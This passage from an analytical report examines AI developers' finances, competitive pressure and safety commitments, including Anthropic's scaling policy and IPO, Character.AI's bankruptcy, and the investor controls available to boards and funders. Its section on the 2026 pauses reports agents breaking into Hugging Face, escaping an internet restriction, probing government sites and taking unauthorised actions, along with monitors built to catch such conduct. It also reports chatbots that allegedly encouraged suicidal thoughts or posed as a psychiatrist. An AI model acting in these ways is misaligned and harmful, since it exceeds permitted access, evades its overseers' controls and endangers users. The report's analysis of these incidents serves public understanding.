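A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be enough. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against that danger, including filters and access controls, at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do.

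The table leaves out the company under the most pressure, one that is level with or behind its rivals when at least one of them is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although it would "strongly consider" a pause. The second promise applies only if every competitor with such a model is careful, so one careless rival cancels it. In Polborn's model of a race, the most reckless player similarly sets the standard for everyone. Anthropic made much the same point in its defence, writing that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

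Anthropic may seldom have the clear lead that the first promise requires. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that even freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and in that case it has no obligation to delay.

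Anthropic can also change the policy, and it published eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026. The board must approve any change, in consultation with the trust that elects most of its members. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders would learn that it had weakened a safeguard but might not be warned beforehand.

### Similar clauses and an older promise

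Other large developers reserved some similar freedom in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta judged a model by whether it would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe, so if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could conclude that its own added little risk.

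In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race models' terms, this is a promise of low enmity, and a laggard willing to help the winner has little reason to cut safety to overtake it.

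OpenAI showed little sign in 2026 of still being guided by the promise. It cut prices and sought new capital to compete with Anthropic, a company whose founders left OpenAI because they wanted to develop AI more safely. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic is not yet close enough to AGI, or does not share its values. Because OpenAI decides both questions itself, nobody could easily show that it had broken the promise. If it kept the promise, it would also have to explain to its investors why it was helping a competitor.

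OpenAI's working rules are in its Preparedness Framework. In a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic defends its conditional promises by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. It says less careful developers would take the lead, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

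The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to convince itself that its models were not dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that declaring a model dangerous could have led to expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy may have a similar weakness, since Anthropic can avoid a delay by deciding that its lead is not significant.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, took much of the responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. When Anthropic went public in November, some safety advocates accused it of abandoning its commitments,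 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

Anthropic's defence is strongest if it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, but every developer can believe this about itself. If they all keep going because they distrust each other, they may all take a risk that each would have agreed to avoid if the others did too.

A conditional promise can help solve this problem if it commits a company to stop when the others stop. Anthropic's second promise partly does this, because it would require the company to match its rivals if they were all careful. In June 2026 Anthropic also said it was prepared to slow or pause if other leading companies and governments accepted the same conditions and everyone could verify them, according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed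 voluntary cooperation between laboratories, with a legal waiver from the American government, until regulation arrived (Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). OpenAI's clause only lets it respond to a careless rival by weakening its own safeguards.

Gan's model gives some reason to think that one laboratory pausing alone could be useful, because rivals in the model did less research when one laboratory slowed down. But the model's laboratories are all equally careful, so it does not test Anthropic's claim that more dangerous developers would take the lead.

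None of these clauses mentions a company's own finances, and Anthropic did not loosen its policy because it was close to failure. It had ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, enough to cover operating losses at that year's rate for about two and a half more years. Its revenue also rose by 88% in February 2026, the month of the change, according to a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget reported in The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The change looks much more like a hurried move in a close race than a gamble for survival.

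### The cost of delay in Anthropic's prospectus

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to disclose risks to investors, and it warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reported. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

That figure does not mean a six-month delay would cost 80% of revenue, because most customers would probably keep using the older model if nothing better were available. They would be more likely to leave if a rival released a better model in the meantime, so the revenue lost to a delay depends heavily on what competitors are doing. This helps explain why Anthropic is so reluctant to pause alone.

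The prospectus also describes the judgment-proof problem unusually directly. Anthropic warned that damage from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). The company might also be unable to get any insurance for some AI risks. CBS News also noted Anthropic's warning that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards.

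John Coffee, a securities-law expert, told the Hindustan Times that warnings like these limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic therefore had good reason to list even dangers it thought remote, and investors should not read the warnings as a plan. The commentator thezvi read the document as an attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

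Amodei's call in September for a slower pace does not commit Anthropic to delaying its current products either. The company said he meant future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That is close to the "highly capable" threshold in its policy. Anthropic could keep both its promise and its position on slowing down while releasing other new models as fast as it liked.

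### Cash, losses and commitments

Anthropic's financial figures are the most reliable of any independent frontier developer's. US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but results for part of a year need not be audited. OpenAI remains private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaked presentations and unnamed sources.

| Developer | Latest results | Cash and new money | Commitments | Basis of the figures |
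|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $131.8 billion at the end of September, then about $105 billion from selling shares | $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year | Prospectus and press reports of it; 2026 figures unaudited |
| OpenAI | Revenue running at $50 billion a year in October; a loss of about $13.5 billion in a quarter | $122 billion raised in March; another $20 billion sought in December | About $1.4 trillion for computing, as of late 2025 | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |
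| xAI | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in June | Part of SpaceX | Press reports on a listed parent |
| Google and Meta | Profits from advertising and other businesses | Both seeking more money for data centres | Large data-centre contracts | Listed companies with audited annual accounts |
| Character.AI | Bankrupt in October | $20 million agreed for some of its assets | Unknown | Press reports |

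The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports Anthropic's third-quarter results, cash and commitments. The company's net loss of $104 billion in nine months was mostly an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that investors could convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash.

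Anthropic's flotation and a private sale of shares raised $107.3 billion, but some of that went to its founders. WGCU reported that they sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. The company received the remaining $105 billion or so, before fees, which would bring its September reserves to about $237 billion.

The commitments are harder to assess because some contracts are easier to leave than others. Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX agreement from early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Cancelling would save about $37 billion a year. But Anthropic might also have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements that it left out of the $895.4 billion because they set no fixed amount (The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026)).

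Some of the borrowing that pays for Anthropic's computing is on other companies' books. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic could not pay the rent, Broadcom might have to repay most of that debt, so it has a reason to care about the risks Anthropic takes.

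The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes the estimate of $50 billion in annual revenue for OpenAI to one person who spoke to Reuters. That person also said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The information about computing commitments comes from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025), which also gave OpenAI's forecast of a $74 billion operating loss in 2028. Anthropic expected to be profitable by then.

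### Who could face ruin

Anthropic could survive several bad years. Suppose its revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate, about $68 billion a year. Its $895 billion of commitments would cost about $90 billion a year if it paid them off evenly over ten years, although some run until 2045. Staff and everything else would cost another $30 billion a year, so it would lose $52 billion a year, and its reserves would last about four and a half years. It could last longer by cancelling contracts.

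A fall in revenue would be more dangerous, and it could happen quickly. The Irish Times reported that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on how much customers used its models, rather than on regular subscriptions. Blodget estimated that monthly revenue growth had dropped to 4% by September, which would still add up to about 60% in a year.

OpenAI could more plausibly fail, because it needs investors to keep covering its losses. The money it raised in March would alone cover the cash it expected to burn in 2026 and 2027 and leave $37 billion, which would last less than another year. But in late 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so OpenAI would probably have to disappoint them badly before they let it fail.

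Google, Meta and xAI could fall behind without being ruined, and Google and xAI would profit from Anthropic's success. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. SpaceX, which owns xAI, expects up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic for computing into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). These interests should make both companies less hostile to Anthropic and give them less reason to gamble on safety, but they would not help if OpenAI won instead.

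Start-ups are the closest to failure, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Most have weaker models than the leading companies, which limits the harm they could do. But a struggling start-up can build its product on an openly released model, as Character.AI did. If such models are only about four months behind the best, a company with very little money may still have a system that needs serious safeguards.

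Second-tier developers fall between them and the frontier. They train strong models of their own without a rich parent company or the leaders' revenue, and they must pay for training while the prices they can charge collapse. Yeni Şafak cites figures from Morningstar, an investment research firm, showing that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and late 2026. A second-tier developer may therefore be capable enough to cause serious harm and poor enough to have little to lose. Few publish accounts, so outsiders may not find out how close one is to failure until it looks for a buyer.

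Several developers could also get into trouble at the same time. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices will fall, debts will become harder to repay and promised revenue will never arrive. Owners of a failing company may be less inclined to gamble if they can expect to sell it for a good price, but in a general slump the likely buyers would be short of money too.

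## What failing, trailing and leading AI companies have done

Character.AI is one of the first well-known AI companies to go bankrupt, and the court case has revealed unusual detail about its last months. If failing developers gamble on safety, Character.AI's safeguards should have weakened as its money ran out. The record is mixed, but its most important safeguard became stricter, and the worst known harm came before the company was in trouble.

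### Harm before distress

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.ai in late 2021. Its chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities or people that users invent, and active users talk to them for an average of two hours a day. In 2023 investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

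In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #512*, 2026). Other families brought similar claims. The company later agreed to settle several of the cases, so the allegations in those cases did not go to trial.

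In August 2024, between the death and the lawsuit, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back both founders. Character.AI's new chief executive concentrated on growth and stopped developing the company's own foundation models, according to Expansión's *Character.ai, del éxito financiero a ser la primera empresa de IA* (2026).

Character.AI offered its chatbots to teenagers when investors were enthusiastic and one of the world's richest companies was about to pay billions for its technology. That looks like the haste of a fast-growing company, or indifference to the risk, rather than a last attempt to survive.

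Such deals leave most liabilities with the original company, but in January 2026 Google joined Character.AI in agreeing to settle suits over injuries to minors, including two suicides, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A day later, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside Character.AI, so founders who leave early may still be liable.

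### Safeguards at a company losing money

By 2025 Character AI was short of money. It spent $18.5 million a month, mostly on computing power, but its revenue in December was only $2.8 million, according to BetaKit. It began showing advertisements in the middle of the year. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) cites news reports from 2025 that the company was considering a sale or another round of funding.

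It also faced criticism for its safety record. In September 2025 a parent told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that companies like Character.AI were releasing addictive and manipulative products "without adequate testing, safeguards, or oversight".

The next month the company announced its strictest safeguard, which would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and reduce that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cited inquiries from regulators as part of the reason for the changes. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Garcia said the age checks meant nothing unless the company explained how they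 would work.

The company restricted a large group of its users even though it was in financial trouble. A year later, minors still held about a tenth of its American accounts, not counting any who had lied about their age. But the restriction may have cost the company very little, because every conversation uses computing power, and teenagers who talked for hours without paying probably cost more than they brought in. Ending their chats also reduced the risk of new lawsuits. The change shows that a distressed company can respond to regulators, but not that it will give up much money for safety.

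Character.AI's other changes were mainly about costs. In 2026 it added in-app purchases, cut staff and used simpler models for some conversations, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026). In August its revenue reached $5.3 million, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so its costs were about $14 million, a quarter less than in 2025. Roughly half of that went to computing and some of the rest to lawyers, although Koebler reported that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

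A simpler model might be worse at noticing that a user is in danger or at staying within its role. Nobody has shown that this happened at Character.AI, but its problems continued. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company after a chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

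### Bankruptcy and the sale

By late summer, managers at Character.AI feared that the company would not survive losing more staff. Disney, which had ordered the company a year earlier to stop using Disney characters, hired most of its employees in September and let them keep the service running. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes the arrangement.

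Character.AI filed on 12 October for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which in the United States lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and skilled staff. It also hoped to resolve all the claims against it together, including the states' investigations, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Disney opened the bidding with a $20 million offer for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology.

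Forty state attorneys general told the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy case that the company had marketed its chatbots "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", National Law Review reported. They wanted conditions that would stop a buyer from weakening the existing safety measures, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*.

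The leading bidder for Character.AI, Smirks and Pangs, was formed in November, one day before Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for an auction. Under the first terms, the sale would have included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the draft contract did not require the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data. They also said that bidders had received information about safety failures that the court had not, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

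Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid worth $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney got a licence for $20 million. Character.ai said the buyer would receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that a judge still had to approve both sales when the company announced the results on 2 December.

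The states' pressure therefore probably protected children's data better than the company's own incentives would have. A company selling everything it owns has a reason to include whatever raises the price, and its creditors may want that too. Chapter 11 helped because the company had to seek approval in public, which gave the states a chance to object and more warning than a private sale would have.

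The two sales bring in $44.7 million in cash. The company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, so unless it has other assets to sell, it cannot pay all its creditors in full. Five families had reached preliminary settlements by October, but anyone who claims later may get little, which is a small-scale example of the judgment-proof problem.

Harm also helped to cause Character.AI's financial distress. The company told the court that possible liabilities from lawsuits had contributed to its failure. Cohn and Wardlaw, by contrast, found no sign that injuries led to debt in their study of American workplaces. Someone who only compared failed AI companies with healthy ones might see Character.AI's bad safety record and wrongly conclude that lack of money had caused it.

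BetaKit doubted that the case showed much about frontier developers, because Character.AI had come to rely on other firms' models. The gamble available to Character.AI was to make its characters more addictive or less restricted, but it mostly did the opposite with teenagers.

### Stability AI

Stability AI, a British developer of image generators, nearly ran out of money before new investors rescued it in June 2024. It had made its least reversible safety decision almost two years earlier, in August 2022, when it let anyone download Stable Diffusion, its best-known model. Users could remove the filter that blocked sexual images, and the company could not take the model back. Two months after the release, investors valued Stability at $1 billion.

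Stability AI may have been more careful when it was short of money. It released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium about two weeks before it announced its financial rescue, and the model often drew badly deformed human bodies. Ars Technica reported at the time that users blamed the deformities on the company's removal of too many sexual images from the training data. If they were right, Stability had accepted a worse model to make it safer. But a less risky model may also have appealed to the investors and business customers the company needed.

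Neither company clearly gambled on safety as it ran out of money, but two cases are too few to rule out that many others would. If half of all failing developers gambled, there would still be a one-in-four chance that neither of two picked at random did. A company that gambles and recovers never reaches bankruptcy court, so outsiders may never learn that it gambled.

### Behind but not broke

Meta fell behind in April 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. It had enough money to try to catch up by spending. That June it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Meta released Muse Spark, the first model produced under Wang, in April 2026.

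Since then Meta has shown signs of both boldness and restraint. In August 2026 it released another model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download, which makes the model's limits much harder to enforce. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay supported his argument that companies could restrain themselves, which he implied made an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. Outsiders have only Meta's word for the reason. But the delay fits the calculation based on Gan's model, in which a laggard with another valuable business has less reason to hurry than one without.

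Elon Musk's company xAI has a weaker record. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began posting antisemitic messages after an update and an effort to make it less "politically correct", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week but didn't publish a safety report for it until August.

xAI's effort to change Grok's politics reflected what Musk wanted from the product, and he would probably have wanted it whatever the company's position. Desperation does not explain it very well, because Grok 4 matched or beat the best rival models on several tests and investors were still willing to give xAI billions of dollars.

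Google also published documentation late when it was ahead. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately topped a popular ranking, but it took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. Late documentation therefore seems to have more to do with the speed of releases than with falling behind. A delay does not prove that a company skipped the tests, but outsiders cannot check them until the model card is published.

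### Capability and safety rankings

A broader comparison needs scores for both capability and safety. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several test results into one capability index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The table ranks the five best-known American developers at the time of the December 2025 edition.

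| Developer | Capability rank | Safety rank | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 3 | C |
| Anthropic | 2, tied with OpenAI | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2, tied with Anthropic | 2 | C+ |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | D |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | D |

Safety grades followed capability only loosely. The two companies with the weakest models had the worst grades, as would be expected if companies that fall behind take more risks with safety. But xAI and Meta had almost the same safety score, although xAI's Grok was only a little behind the leading models and Meta's Llama 4 was far behind. Google had the best model and the lowest grade of the three leaders.

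Leaders might do better for other reasons. The panel gives credit for published policies and test results, so a company that publishes little will get a low grade even if it is careful in private. A good safety record may also help a company take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies often became more interested in the same practice.

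The ranking also cannot show whether a company became less careful as it fell behind, as the theory predicts it would. Testing that would require several years of grades for the same companies, and some of them would have to change places in that time. The top three have stayed close together. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index when it launched in November 2026, compared with 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*. Two larger and slower models scored higher than all three.

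### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, published in September. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

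A longer interruption began in September. On the 20th an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, the Press Trust of India reported. It then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use software tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters.

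Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

Anthropic had its own accidents in the summer, when its models took unauthorised actions in tests it had chosen to run without their normal limits on hacking. It paused some training. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

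On 30 November Anthropic announced a further delay of at least six weeks. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027. It wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic says it will wait longer if that work is not good enough by January.

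Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier, it will try not using the model for research to make later models more capable, although staff may still use it for safety research. More than 100 employees will join the dozens who had already moved to safety and related work, and the company will train and run its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had postponed some launches and the full internal use of an advanced model.

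Even so, Anthropic's six-week delay was not very long. Amodei called it substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But WPXI also reported that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would still achieve in a year what took 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects during the delay. It released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

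Google also kept releasing models, but it did not drop every release limit. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised frontier-level intelligence for complex work at a lower cost. According to Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched*, Google said the model had safeguards against severe misuse and planned to offer a cybersecurity version only to trusted defenders.

Google launched Neon 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, so Google was not trying to exploit the delay. But the launch shows how little Anthropic could slow down without losing customers. Webtekno reported that, by Google's figures, Neon cost 50% to 80% less per task than other leading models.

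### Why the leaders held back

The accidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Each pause followed a failure to contain the company's agents, and OpenAI said it needed better safeguards before continuing. Even a company that cared only about money might have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened away customers. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI would accept some delay once a danger was obvious, but not how it would respond to one that had not yet caused trouble.

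Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Still, the summer's accidents had shown that models could behave in unintended ways, which is one of the problems the extra time is meant to address. Anthropic probably had more freedom than OpenAI to choose the timing, but it had not discovered the need for a delay on its own.

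Anthropic could also easily afford the delay, which it announced 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had reserves of perhaps $237 billion. A company with six months of cash would use up almost a quarter of it by waiting six weeks. Anthropic may also have lost less than the delay suggests, because it could use chips meant for pretraining to serve paying customers or do other research.

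Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that does not mean investors approved of the delay. Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic replace software bought from other firms, and Mynavi News reported that this passage attracted investors' attention. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell the same day. Anthropic's shares may have risen simply because investors concluded that it could take business from those companies.

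Wealth may make restraint possible, but it does not guarantee it. Google is rich and announced no comparable delay, while Anthropic held back its first model long before it was rich. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because the company was unsure how safe Claude was and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to lead the market when it had no sales, although this is his own account and makes his company look good.

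OpenAI also delayed a downloadable model in July 2025 without any publicly known accident. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests, PhoneArena reported. OpenAI had already postponed the release once. The company was losing a lot of money, but investors were still eager to cover its losses, so the delay did not threaten its survival.

A more cynical explanation is that leaders slow down to win rules that would bind their rivals. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as a demonstration of principles he wanted Congress to put into law. If every company had to slow down, a leading one would be less likely to lose its place and could spend less on the race. Amodei had already warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. A company that believes this wants common rules for the sake of safety, but a company that only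 wished to protect its profits would want them too.

Some details count against the cynical explanation. Anthropic accepted the delay before any rule required it, and one may never follow. The restriction on using new models for research would also hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because its business plan depends on AI systems helping to build their successors. But a 14-day trial is a small commitment, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

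The commentator thezvi accepted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so. He wrote that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders may not notice. That fairly describes its conduct in 2026, since the accidents, the money and the campaign for regulation all gave it reasons to slow down in the same few months.

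Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test. By then its competitors may have released stronger models, and another postponement would be harder to present as a brief delay by a company that had just completed the largest initial public offering on record. If Anthropic waits again because the security work is unfinished, it will be giving up more than it did in November. If it starts on time, outsiders will need to know whether it met its own standard or lowered it.

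## What investors and boards can do

Anthropic could easily afford its November delay. At a company that can't afford a delay, investors and board members may be the only people able to stop a gamble on safety, and some of them would gain from the gamble.

### Who wants the gamble

In the earlier worked example, a gamble raises a failing developer's chance of survival from 10% to 28.5%, an average gain of $1.85 billion to its owners, but brings a 5% chance of a disaster that costs other people $200 billion. Four investors might have money in that developer:

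- A venture fund owns 10% of the shares, and its other holdings are unrelated start-ups.
- A lender has lent $2 billion. If the company keeps its safeguards and fails, a sale of its assets repays $1.6 billion. If it spends its last cash on the gamble and fails, the sale repays $0.8 billion. After a disaster the lender gets nothing.
- A technology investor owns 10% of the developer and $20 billion of shares in its rivals. A disaster would cut the value of those rivals by 30%, as governments restricted AI and customers took fright.
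- An index fund owns 4% of every company on the stock market, including the developer. Companies on the market would bear half of the $200 billion.

| Investor | Average gain or loss on the developer | Average loss on other holdings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | +$185 million | None | +$185 million |
| Lender | −$538 million | None | −$538 million |
| Technology investor | +$185 million | −$300 million | −$115 million |
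| Index fund | +$74 million | −$200 million | −$126 million |

The venture fund gains for the same reason the owners did. It can also tolerate failure, because venture funds expect most of their companies to disappoint and a few to make up for the losses. The technology investor owns just as much of the developer, but it should oppose the gamble if a disaster would cost its other holdings more than $3.7 billion. The index fund also opposes the gamble, but it counts only harm that lowers share prices, so its losses might be small if most of the damage were deaths.

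Real investors have mixed motives. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and the next month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Having a stake in both companies makes it resemble the technology investor. But in the same deal Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), so Microsoft also wants Anthropic to survive and keep spending.

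The investors with the most reason to object may have little say. As thezvi noted, Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Index funds may soon have to buy Anthropic, which could join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 days of trading, but the founders' special share will let them outvote all the public shareholders combined.

### Conditions on the money

Investors have the most influence before they pay. They can release funding in stages, each only after the company meets a condition. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of 2025 would have shrunk to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors could set a safety condition in the same way, such as an independent tester's report on each new model.

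A desperate company could look for a lenient tester, or keep its strongest model for internal use so that the condition never applied. It could also count on investors to give way, because an investor that withholds a payment the company needs to survive destroys its own stake. An escrow agent who holds the money and may pay only when the tester signs off would find it easier to refuse. Deadlines can make things worse. If the next payment depends on a launch, a company with two months of cash and three months of testing left has a strong reason to cut the tests.

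A covenant could forbid the company from releasing a model before running certain tests, or require it to report a theft of its model within days. Breaking the covenant could give investors a veto over releases or let a lender demand early repayment. But companies in trouble are good at finding gaps in contracts. In 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew used gaps in its loan agreement to move valuable brand rights to a subsidiary outside its lenders' reach. A developer could similarly move a model to an affiliate that the covenant did not cover, or call a full release a "research preview". It could also hide a breach.

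Investors could instead insist on a reserve that the company may spend only on safeguards. The reserve would need to cover the company's losses during testing as well as the tests themselves, because the delay costs far more than the tests. If three months of testing cost $50 million and the company loses $300 million a month, it needs $950 million to finish the tests. Managers could drain the reserve by classifying ordinary researchers as safety staff, or borrow against it. A separate trustee could prevent both, and also keep the money from other creditors in a bankruptcy.

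The last tool is a sale or wind-down planned in advance. Investors and founders might agree that the company will look for a buyer when it has nine months of cash left, while it still has something to sell. This removes the option of gambling on safety first and selling later. The agreement also needs terms for the models, because a buyer may want them without their safety filters, and a company that has closed cannot protect them from theft.

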